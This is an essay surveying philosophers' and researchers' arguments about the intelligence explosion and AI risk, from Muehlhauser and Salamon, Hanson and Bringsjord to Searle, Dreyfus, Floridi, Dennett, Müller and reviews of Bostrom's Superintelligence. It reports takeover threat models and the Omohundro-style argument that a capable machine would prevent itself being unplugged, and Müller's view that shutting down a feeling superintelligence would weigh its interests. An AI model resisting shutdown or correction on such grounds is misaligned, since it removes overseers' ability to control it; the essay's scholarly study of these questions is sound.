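Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, wrote the first chapter after the introduction, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would be enormously beneficial. While the volume's reviewers had the chapter, Muehlhauser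 asked a forum's readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*.

They assumed much less than Kurzweil did. Their case does not depend on faster hardware, accelerating progress or conscious machines. They thought it would be misguided to be 90 per cent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They admitted that their own estimate, "a significant probability", was not scientific.

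Their case for the second claim is mostly a list of advantages a machine would have over a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and a brain has no more than about 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer could fill a warehouse. Software is also easy to copy. When a person learns to work 10 per cent better, only one worker improves, but when a program does, its owner can replace every other copy with the better one.

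In a footnote that draws on work by Robin Hanson, they explain why the change could come suddenly. Suppose machines do part of the work of designing AI almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If machines do half the work, the whole job goes twice as fast, and if they do 51 per cent, only 2.04 times as fast. But at 98 per cent it goes 50 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, 100 times. At 100 per cent, nobody has to wait for people. Thorstad later used the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion in his objection about bottlenecks.

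Muehlhauser and Salamon expected such machines to have no reason to bargain with us, so they thought our safety would depend on the machines' goals. They doubted that anyone could give precise goals to a copied brain or an evolved program, because these might have no place to put them. They wanted safety work to stay ahead of capability work, and suggested that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

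Hanson's reply, which a forum user later reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, did not dispute the forecast, but he thought the details about AI were mostly irrelevant. He argued that human capacities have grown at an increasing rate and that human values have changed faster as capacities grew faster, so older people live to see more powerful younger people whose values they dislike. He illustrated this by quoting Muehlhauser and Salamon's description of the danger from machines, with "machines" replaced by "descendants".

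Hanson thought that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted far more than the modest success parents have had in passing on their values. He called people with this aim "value totalitarians", by analogy with governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan would work only if every team building AI agreed on good values, or if the first team to succeed had good values and then stopped the rest. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he still thought the option deserved consideration.

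The objection to concentrated power is serious, because Muehlhauser and Salamon did want a single AI to be able to stop all the others. The comparison with children is weaker. Hanson had made a similar point against Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered it in a footnote, saying that earlier conflicts between generations did not threaten the whole species. The forum user added that we could also call a computer virus our "descendant", and this would not oblige us to treat it like a child. Another reader thought Hanson had misread Muehlhauser and Salamon as worrying about copied human brains, but their sentence explicitly includes whole brain emulations.

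Hanson and his opponents could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Printing the commentary directly after the chapter made this easy to see. But the format did not let chapter authors respond, whereas Chalmers had answered all his commentators at length.

### Belief without evidence

The six chapters in the "Skepticism" part are directed at different claims. In its report, a panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence doubted that people would lose control of AI, which is an objection to the risk itself. The futurist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil's extrapolations, arguing that technologies grow along S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten, as telephone ownership does when nearly everyone has a telephone. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted the acceleration but thought that the next leap would be no more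 important than earlier ones, such as the emergence of life. People worried about extinction could agree with him, since a leap that is ordinary by cosmic standards could still wipe out humanity.

In the most philosophical of the six chapters, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accuse believers in the singularity of fideism, the view that one ought to believe certain things despite having little or no evidence for them. The most extreme fideists believe self-contradictory claims, and Kierkegaard is the usual example.

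Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello first say which beliefs they have in mind, namely beliefs about events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. Their models are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. They say the singularity has the same structure, though not that it is supernatural. If it were coming, rational people would change how they live, and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

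They then say how one could justify such a belief. They borrow a nine-step scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which descends from certain through evident, beyond reasonable doubt and probable to counterbalanced, where the evidence favours neither side, and then continues for four more steps. The existence of a coffee cup in front of you is evident but not certain, since you might be hallucinating. A rationalist needs a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist needs to perceive the event or the beings involved. Anyone who believes without meeting either standard is a fideist.

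The three then test Chalmers's argument, without his time limits or his clause about defeaters. They accept that it is valid, so its success depends on its premises. They argue that the first premise, that people will create human-level AI, is not certain, because there is no contradiction in supposing that human minds do something no ordinary computer can do. This is the argument from computation that Chalmers answered in his reply to Bringsjord. They also argue that the premise is not evident, because nothing about existing machines suggests that human-level AI is coming. In their view, a bright toddler made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to converse, and no machine could write the simple programs that beginners write from a mathematical description.

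They also doubted that the premises were even probable, since work on mechanical reasoning goes back to Aristotle and machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument" and added that anyone who claims machines will probably be more intelligent than people must know how their intelligence would differ. Chalmers had agreed that the difference cannot be speed, and they had searched the literature for another account without finding one.

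The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom the editors asked to reply, was not much troubled by the word "fideist". He thought that pure rationalism was little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He added that some faith does no harm, because without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but also invent less. He also denied that speed is trivial. If a machine could pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person, we could run it faster. At a thousand times human speed, for example, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and expected much more, but it is at least a definite account of the difference speed would make.

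Bringsjord and his co-authors had tried to rule out such answers. They wrote that we already know a method for playing perfect chess, so we would not be impressed if aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to use it. But the aliens would win every game. Anyone worried about AI needs to know whether a machine could beat us at things that matter, not whether it would do so by a new kind of thinking or only a faster one. We can also know that a difference in ability exists without knowing what it consists in, just as a beginner can be sure that a grandmaster plays better without being able to explain how.

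The futurist Michael Anissimov attacked the argument from computation. He wrote that most cognitive scientists think intelligence is a collection of mental routines that a computer could run, and that the history of science is full of failed attempts to show that humans are special. This does not prove the first premise, but it counts against treating the opposite view as a serious rival.

The fideism argument has two further weaknesses. Nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened yet, so the empiricist standard rules out all forecasts. The weakest rationalist standard is too easy to meet. If each of the three premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, then each is probable, but the chance that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A believer could therefore meet the standard and still probably be wrong, which is a better reason for doubt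 than any the chapter gives.

Their evidence about machines is also out of date. AI systems now converse fluently and write far more difficult programs than beginners do. Vinge suspected in his reply that the programming task was already within reach in 2012.

Most importantly, the charge applies only to people who are confident that a singularity will happen. Muehlhauser and Salamon said only that it had a significant probability. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance doesn't believe it will happen, but may still think the danger worth preparing for. To show that this worry is unreasonable, a critic would need to show that the probability is negligible, and the chapter making the charge doesn't try to. It ends by saying that believers in the singularity are fideists but may turn out to be right.

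An earlier version, an abstract on the project's blog, was less polite. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) wrote that belief in the Singularity is not to be taken seriously unless people welcome it as "a religious view of the lowest order". The printed chapter does not use that phrase.

### Immortality as software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also compared the singularity with religion, but she focused on the promise that people will live forever as software. Kurzweil and Moravec expected future machines to store human minds as patterns of information, and Tipler expected them to resurrect the dead in simulations. Proudfoot compared these hopes with passages from Isaiah and St Paul, and with Maimonides's doctrine that God can return the soul to the body. She explained the appeal of such hopes using terror management theory, a psychological theory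 which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to beliefs that make death seem less final.

In a footnote she says that this no more falsifies the singularity hypothesis than it does the claims of religion. Her case against software immortality is instead about personal identity. Suppose a computer scans Ann's brain and runs two copies of her. If each copy is Ann, then the copies are the same person, although they may live in different places and never meet. If neither is Ann, then a single copy would not be Ann either, because whether it is Ann cannot depend on whether a second copy was made. Some philosophers, such as Parfit, reply that having such a successor is about as good as surviving, even if the successor isn't you.

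In his commentary, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed with the comparison. He thought it hardly needed a psychological explanation, since some of these writers had plainly taken their ideas from religion, and Tipler was a devout Catholic. But he called the argument about identity "nitpicking". Ordinary identity is vague, he wrote, and almost everything about him, including his memories and personality, had changed since birth. He was the same person because the changes had been continuous. A program that appears decades after somebody's death breaks that continuity, and it lacks the person's body and surroundings. He thought people might achieve a kind of immortality by gradually replacing their body parts with electronic ones.

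Heylighen's criterion poses a problem for resurrection, as he intended, but it does not address the case in which the computer makes two copies of Ann while she is alive and well. Proudfoot's argument is better than Heylighen allows.

None of this bears on the risk from AI, since machines that cannot make anyone immortal might still be able to kill everyone. One of Proudfoot's minor points even supports those who worry about that risk. She accused Tipler of unjustified anthropomorphism for supposing that a godlike future intelligence would love us. She said theologians have often warned that we cannot infer God's moral attitudes from our own, and that the same caution should apply to superhuman minds. Yudkowsky had been giving that warning about AI for years.

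### The slowdown hypothesis

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accepted that human-like machines are possible and found none of the philosophical arguments against them compelling. But based on the recent history of AI and neuroscience, they thought progress was slowing down, not speeding up, so they doubted that a machine with human abilities would soon lead to one with much greater abilities.

The editors assigned the reply to Yudkowsky. He took the hypothesis to mean that each extra unit of effort yields less and less intelligence, and argued that history shows the reverse. Evolution took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, than from there to us. Our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold, and he thought it odd to describe what followed, from stone tools to modern technology, as a diminishing return. He argued that an explosion would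 be avoided only if returns fell sharply just after the human level, when intelligent machines begin to improve themselves.

The evidence about evolution is suggestive, but natural selection does not aim at intelligence, so the timing of large brains may depend more on when their benefits justified the extra food they required than on how hard they were to produce. The evidence about technology is weaker because Yudkowsky assumed that roughly constant effort had produced growing results, which Thorstad's figures on computer chips contradict.

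Yudkowsky's tone was harsh. He wrote that nobody who denied the intelligence explosion had even tried to model it realistically. In his view, they either ignored the feedback from machines to their own design or, like Plebe and Perconti, made up plausible mathematics that history contradicts.

The slowdown hypothesis is more relevant to the risk than Proudfoot's argument is, because slow progress would give engineers longer to correct a bad goal. But a machine that reaches superintelligence in a century could be as dangerous as one that does so in a week if nobody uses the time to correct its goal.

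### Reception

Several endorsements on the publisher's page for Eden and colleagues praise the format. The philosopher Patrick Lin liked the short critical responses because they "keep the discussion honest". The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey was impressed that scepticism had a whole section and not "just a token chapter". Hutter wrote that the singularity had at last become a "scientifically acceptable topic". Publishers choose such remarks to sell books, and Hutter had written on the subject himself, but another endorser, the futurist David Wood, still mentioned the subject's "present-day immaturity".

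The blogger Bayesian Investor was less enthusiastic. Reviewing Singularity Hypotheses in 2013, he found the papers "of widely varying quality", with some close to the Singularity Institute's way of thinking and others completely different. He was most interested in a chapter by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who argued that nothing was likely to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, but he thought they underestimated how much slow physical experiments would limit a machine.

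A. P. Nazaretyan published a four-page review of Eden and colleagues' volume in *Minds and Machines* in 2014. It cites two works, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nazaretyan's own book on "mega-history" and global forecasting. Both concern long historical trends, not what a superintelligent machine would want, which was the subject of *The Superintelligent Will*, published in the same journal two years earlier.

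The most critical remark came from Müller (2014), a philosopher who shared the volume's interest in the subject. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his introduction to papers from a conference he had organised with Bostrom, he wrote that discussions of the singularity encourage amateurism and "vitriolic exchanges", even in academically respectable publications, and gave the comments in Eden and colleagues as his example. He thought the word "singularity" was by then largely discredited among academics, apart from Chalmers's article and the debate that followed it.

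This is fair to Yudkowsky's commentary and perhaps to Hanson's "totalitarians", but less so to the rest. Vinge responded "Tell me more!" to the programming task that Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed, and Rapaport replied to Arel with an invitation to talk.

The commentaries raised the arguments' academic standing a little. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had appeared in a university-press book without any philosopher's reply, but here Allen, Rapaport and Vallverdú all replied to people who held the view. However, the editors had commissioned the replies, as the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had done with Chalmers, and the commentators came from a small circle. Five of the 21 commentaries were by contributors who had also written chapters, and Vinge wrote three more. Kurzweil replied to a chapter by Modis that attacked him. The commentaries are good evidence of what the two sides disagreed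 about, but they do little to show that anyone else was interested.

Few people seem to have joined the discussion. Under the blog version of the fideism abstract, a reader wondered whether his was the only comment on any of the project's posts. A forum user reprinted Hanson's reply because people who followed a link to the chapter tended not to realise they could scroll down to the reply.

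## Philosophers who dismissed the risk: arguments from mind and agency

Besides the sceptics who wrote chapters for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, several more famous philosophers dismissed the risk, mostly in magazines, newsletters and blogs. John Searle thought that computers have no minds and so cannot turn against us. Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI research was getting no closer to real intelligence. Luciano Floridi and Daniel Dennett thought that talk of superintelligence distracts people from more urgent dangers, and Massimo Pigliucci mostly found the idea ridiculous.

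### Searle: no mind, no malice

Searle had argued since 1980 that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes back answers that make sense to a native speaker, all without understanding a word. Searle thought that a computer is in the same position, because it too only rearranges symbols.

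In October 2014 he used this conclusion against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an essay for the *New York Review of Books*. His argument comes to this:

1. A computer goes through a series of electrical changes, which count as calculation or thought only because conscious people interpret them that way.
2. So a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own, however cleverly it behaves.
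3. A superintelligent computer could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
4. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up by themselves and kill us.

The Effective Altruism Forum user Forumite (2022) remarked in *Searle vs Bostrom* that if Searle is right, many people who work on AI risk are wasting their time.

Searle illustrated the first step with a pocket calculator. A person who adds 2 and 2 really computes, he said, whatever anyone else thinks, but a calculator doing the same sum only undergoes electrical events until someone reads the display as "4". New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls this a semantic quibble, because if engineers built a machine that could argue with us about whether it was intelligent, it would hardly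 matter what we called it.

Searle had reviewed a book by Floridi in the same essay, and Floridi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that some facts depend on an observer even though the observer can't choose them. Whether something is food depends on the animal that eats it, but sand is never food for humans. One could say the same about chess, since nobody could interpret a brick as having beaten a grandmaster. Searle answered that information in books and computers still exists only because conscious minds do.

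The second step relies on the Chinese room, and not everyone shares the intuitions behind it. *AI prediction case study 3*, a forum post, lists several of these intuitions, including that the man in the room is relevantly like a program and that people, unlike him, really grasp meanings. But the larger argument fails even if Searle is right about the Chinese room.

The argument goes wrong in moving from "no motive" to "no danger". Searle accepted that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, since nobody cares whether a computer that flies planes is conscious. He made an exception for malice, which he thought had to be real to be a threat. But an autopilot that flies into a mountain kills the passengers without any malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thought Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in what it does.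 Yudkowsky had criticised Hibbard's plan for teaching machines about happiness, but the two agreed on this point.

Searle accepted that people could program robots to kill, or misuse computers in other ways. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises this part of his view by comparing computers with other tools, from fires to nuclear reactions. The comparison with fire is apt but not reassuring, since fire has no will and has still burned down cities that nobody meant to burn. Software can also cause harm that nobody intended. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) recounts how faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

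Bostrom had also warned against the mistake Searle suspected him of making. In his 2012 paper, he noted that people say a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, and that they are just as quick to project human passions onto machines. He allowed that a powerful system might have nothing resembling beliefs or desires. In a footnote to the book Searle was reviewing, he wrote that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that Searle does not mention this footnote.

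Searle allowed that an artificial brain might produce consciousness if it reproduced what brains do physically, and not just their computations, much as an artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle. He knew of nobody in AI who had seriously tried to build one. If somebody succeeded, the machine could have real motives, and his argument gives no reason to expect good ones.

Selmer Bringsjord, who had called belief in the singularity a kind of faith, published an attempt to refute Searle. Pietarinen, in *What your computer still can't know*, then tried to refute Bringsjord by appealing to limits on what computers can work out when nobody observes their output. A letter to The New York Review of Books praised Searle's essay for showing that much talk about information and computation is confused. Searle may well have been right about that but still have drawn the wrong conclusion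 about danger.

### Winning at chess without understanding it

One of Searle's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that to play chess, Kasparov must be conscious that he is playing and that a knight threatens his queen. Deep Blue did not literally play, he argued, because it was conscious of nothing. Floridi and Pigliucci had similar views of chess programs. Pigliucci wrote that Deep Blue was better at chess than Kasparov but not more intelligent, and Floridi wrote that even a phone now plays better than a master.

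Even if all three are right, Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. Anyone whose life depended on beating it would want to know how good its moves were before asking whether it counted as a chess player.

Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, used chess to show that a program can also acquire aims that nobody gave it. Programs score positions using many adjustable numbers, which they tune by playing against themselves. Suppose a program counts having both rooks on the c-file as worth an extra 0.2 of a pawn. It plays 1,000 fast games against a copy that uses 0.4, and the copy wins 540 of them. The program adopts the higher number, and after many such changes it steers both rooks to the c-file whenever the position suits it, though no programmer told it to.

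If Searle insists that a chess program has no real desire to put its rooks on the c-file, Häggström is willing to call it a "z-desire", with "z" for zombie. The program moves the rooks there either way. Similarly, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could form a z-desire to get rid of humanity, which would be no less dangerous than a real one.

This is a good answer to Searle, but the argument for AI risk has to establish more than the chess example does. The chess program chooses among legal moves in a game whose rules never change, and it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. MIRI accepts that a machine able to control events in the physical world would need more general methods than Deep Blue's, because it would have to learn how each new environment works. A sceptic could say that this kind of learning requires real understanding, so a machine without a mind would be helpless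 outside games, however well it played them.

Searle could not easily have argued that broad competence requires a mind, because, as Häggström notes, he had admitted that a program could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. And if broad competence does require a mind, then a machine that achieved it would have a mind, and its motives would be real. This line of thought is therefore reassuring only if machines will never be that competent, which is a claim about engineering.

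### Dreyfus: no progress towards AI

Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, made a claim of this kind. He restated his case in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, in the article printed directly after Bostrom's.

Dreyfus accused AI researchers of what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the first step fallacy, taking early success as evidence that they would eventually succeed completely, though a serious obstacle might lie ahead. Someone who climbs a hill gets nearer to the sky, but this is no reason to think that more climbing will get them there. Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to believe that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

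Bar-Hillel's best-known example of an obstacle to machine translation is the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a toy box that a boy has been looking for and has just found. Readers know the pen is a playpen because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a translation program could not have enough knowledge of this sort. Dreyfus thought even a huge store of facts would not be enough, because people need a sense of the situation to know which facts matter. If someone whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, it might mean a tiny box inside a fountain pen. Dreyfus therefore thought that researchers who tried to write down the features and rules of intelligence were bound to fail.

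According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, an article in *AI & Society*, Dreyfus advised researchers in 1965 to aim for a partnership in which computers process discrete symbols, which they do best, and people do the rest. He saw the singularity as technology turning into religion. He suggested that its believers accept that they have mortal bodies, and perhaps even enjoy it.

If Dreyfus was right that nobody was getting closer to AI, there was little point in worrying about an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers's argument does not commit the fallacy, because it relies on copying the brain rather than on what AI programs had achieved.

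The evidence since 2012 has gone against Dreyfus. METR estimates the longest tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on tasks that mostly involve software. Progress in mathematics has been even more visible. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

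Any current chatbot can explain both sentences about the pen. These systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, so Dreyfus may have been right about why programs built from hand-written rules got stuck. But his conclusion that researchers had no reason to think they were making progress no longer holds.

Dreyfus's warning about extrapolation holds up better. METR found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would double ten times in three years, from 27 hours to about 27,600, or nearly fourteen working years. This may happen, but anyone who concludes from the curve alone that it must is making the mistake Bar-Hillel described. However, critics who expect the curve to flatten now need to say where and why, because the obstacles Dreyfus named did not stop it.

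Computers' success at mathematics does not refute Searle's argument about minds, because he never predicted that they would fail at it. On his view, a computer that settles an open problem does what a calculator does on a larger scale, and mathematicians supply the meaning. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published two months after Searle's death that September, still uses the Chinese room to distinguish what AI does from human thought. But the mathematical results show that this distinction matters little for predicting what a machine can achieve. A proof is valid whether or not the machine that found it understood it, and a plan could likewise be effective without the machine understanding it.

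### Floridi and Dennett: the wrong danger

Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, disagreed with both Searle and Bostrom. In a 2015 essay for an American Philosophical Association newsletter, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, he described the two sides as rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. "AItheists" such as Searle believe computers only shuffle symbols, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thought true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible".

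He agreed that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and nobody prepares for them. He added that a relative you have never heard of could have just died and left you $10 million, but you would be foolish to spend the money. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that we must act because a dangerous superintelligence is possible, as some readers of the orthogonality thesis do.

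Floridi also mocked forecasts that extrapolate a trend indefinitely. He quoted a joke from *The Economist* about American turkeys, whose average weight had risen from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds. If the trend continued, they would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. The joke works against Kurzweil, but Bostrom and Chalmers did not rely on such trends.

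Floridi's main reason for calling AI implausible was that nobody had any idea how to begin building it, partly because we understand our own brains so poorly. MIRI had already replied to a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that an informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that people would soon fly in machines heavier than air, but no reason to be confident that it would take centuries. Likewise, not knowing how to build AI doesn't show that it is far off. People also built the AI systems of 2026 without first working out how the brain produces intelligence.

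Floridi was so confident that he offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. No program won it by then.

Floridi worried about human misuse of digital technology, along with poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. "H.A.L." in his title stands for "Humanity At Large". Chalmers's answer to Dennett and McDermott applies here too, since AI risk can be important even if these problems matter more.

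Floridi's own account of technology is also less reassuring than he supposed. He thought that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were outperforming us at more and more tasks because we had filled the world with data and devices that suit them. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates better than a person does without thinking better. But if machines of this kind became better than us at strategy, persuasion and engineering, their inability to think would not protect us. Floridi nevertheless called any apocalyptic vision of AI silly, as if a machine had to understand what it was doing to be dangerous.

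Dennett dismissed the worry about a singularity in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), an essay for the website Edge. He compared the singularity to the tale that you will die if you sneeze, belch and fart at the same time, since both sound just about possible in principle and have a punch line that makes people shudder. He named Chalmers, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as converts who made the idea hard to laugh off. The comparison with an urban legend may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

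Dennett feared that people would hand control of their civilisation to machines that cannot think. Each step makes sense at the time. People already use calculators for arithmetic and satellite navigation instead of maps. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. People overestimate how much such programs understand, as they did with Eliza, a simple early conversation program, and so trust them with jobs they were not designed for. Meanwhile, people's own skills decline. Dennett thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society within days. He had made a similar complaint about our dependence on the internet in his commentary on Chalmers.

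Dennett and Bostrom both described dangers that do not require machines to be conscious or malicious. Dennett expected harm from people giving machines more authority than their intelligence justified, whereas Bostrom expected it from machines that were too good at pursuing the wrong goal. Someone could worry about both, and the first might lead to the second, because people used to letting machines decide would find it harder to take back control from a machine smarter than they were.

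### Pigliucci: ridicule and the reasons behind it

Pigliucci, a philosopher of science trained in biology, heard Chalmers speak about the singularity at the City University of New York in 2009 and described the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He mocked Chalmers's haircut, wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and said he ended up sounding "more cuckoo than trekkie fans at their annual convention". When readers complained, Pigliucci replied that a blog is not a place for scholarly discussion.

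He argued that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to disprove them. On the first point, a commenter linked to a recording and said it contained the definitions, and Chalmers's article certainly does. On the second, the article gives reasons, including arguments from brain emulation and evolution, although its reasons for expecting proportionate gains are thin.

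Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Chalmers denied having used that word, but several of Pigliucci's colleagues told Pigliucci that Chalmers had. In his article, Chalmers shares Pigliucci's distrust of such forecasts.

Pigliucci thought the easiest way to deal with a threatening AI would be to unplug it. This was a natural suggestion in 2009, but Omohundro, whom Pigliucci did not mention, had already argued that a capable machine would have reason to prevent this. The most prominent objection in Pigliucci's post that still has some force is that an analysis of defeaters was missing, which Chalmers later supplied.

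The post is more useful as evidence of the subject's reputation. Pigliucci explained that he wrote at such length because talks like Chalmers's give philosophy a bad name. Chalmers was already famous and could withstand the mockery. A graduate student who read the post, and the comments that called it "brilliant" and "hilarious", might reasonably have chosen another topic.

### Müller: must a superintelligence have goals?

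Müller thought that even a small chance of extinction justified research. But in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* he questioned the assumption, which nearly everyone in the debate made, that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, "rather like us".

He thought that it might instead have no individuality and no goals, perhaps because it had no body, desires or conscious experience. The arguments of Dreyfus, Searle and more recent cognitive scientists suggested to him that AI was unlikely to develop into a full agent. This is a better use of Searle's arguments than Searle's own, because the conclusion is only that we should not assume a machine without a mind will pursue goals, not that such a machine is harmless. If it has no goals, the instrumental convergence thesis does not apply to it, since that thesis is about the means agents use to achieve their goals.

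However, companies may build agents deliberately, because a system that also carries out the work is more useful than one that only answers questions. By 2026 they were selling AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. These systems mostly take their goals from their users, and the depth of their agency is debatable, but they do more than answer questions.

Müller also asked whether something that cannot feel pleasure or pain can have goals, as opposed to "a technical 'utility function'". A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nothing matters to it, so if goals require feeling, neither the thermostat nor the chess program has any.

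Häggström's reply to Searle applies here too, because a machine with only a utility function would still choose whatever scored highest. But Müller, unlike Searle, concluded that if having goals does require feeling, a superintelligence with goals would be a moral patient, a being whose suffering matters for its own sake. Engineers who planned to switch it off or rewrite its goals would then have to consider its interests as well as ours.

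Müller allowed that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being an agent, but asked what we would then know about it. Yudkowsky had advised against making claims about all possible minds, and Müller thought the advice applied even more strongly to the larger set of possible intelligent systems. He worried that work on the subject might come to look more like theology than like science or analytic philosophy. He published the papers anyway, because he thought cautious progress was better than none.

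## Reviews of Superintelligence and Danaher's objection from untestable danger

The book Searle reviewed, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gave academic readers all four claims in one continuous argument. Few of the ideas were new. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review article with the same main title, Ben Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward every big idea in the book. Goertzel compared Bostrom with Chalmers, who had also given a philosopher's treatment to ideas that others had stated informally. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, found the case for orthogonality much the same as in the 2012 paper. But Brundage (2015) pointed out in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that before the book, readers had to piece the argument together, mostly from conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

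### What the reviewers disputed

Brundage, who had written about the limits of machine ethics the year before, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. He accepted orthogonality and convergence, and thought Bostrom had refuted the assumption that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. He was less sure about the intelligence explosion.

In the book, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is the effort people or machines put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the effort is 10 and the difficulty is 5, so the system gains 2 points a month. Suppose the effort then rises to 100 after the system passes what Bostrom calls the crossover point, where it does most of the work of improving itself. The system now gains 20 points a month if the difficulty is still 5, but only 2 if the difficulty has risen to 50.

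Brundage cited two people who doubted that effort would outpace difficulty. The researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when they get more funding, a rough measure of effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop both machines and people at some point, and thought this could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Brundage concluded that preparing for an intelligence explosion was worthwhile, though perhaps not "the essential task of our age", as Bostrom called it.

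In his *Minds and Machines* review, *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, the Düsseldorf philosopher Thorn summarised both theses without disputing either. He thought Bostrom had shown that there are credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. His one objection was that Bostrom had been too optimistic about giving a machine good standards of evidence. Bostrom relied on a mathematical result that reasoners who start with different opinions will eventually agree if they update on enough shared evidence. For example, two machines with opposite hunches about a coin will agree on its bias after ten thousand tosses. Thorn replied that somebody must first tell the machine what counts as evidence. If one machine also accepts every toss that anyone reports online, the two may never agree. If he was right, a safe superintelligence is harder to build than Bostrom thought.

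The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) was much more critical in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. His review, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in March 2015, praises the opening survey of routes to superintelligence as the best he had seen, then attacks most of the rest. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and assumes that more of it brings correspondingly more power. A machine that runs ten times faster, he wrote, can do only what a slower one could do in ten times as long.

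MIRI, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, answered that Bostrom had offered his equations only as illustrations, and that saving time was the advantage he was worried about. In an hour, a machine thinking a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of human thinking. MIRI admitted that speed would help less if a discovery depended on slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator.

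Davis disputed the danger that Bostrom inferred from orthogonality and convergence, though he named neither. He thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine able to manipulate people would have to solve it anyway. He saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understood our morality to follow it. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the machine could not manipulate, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

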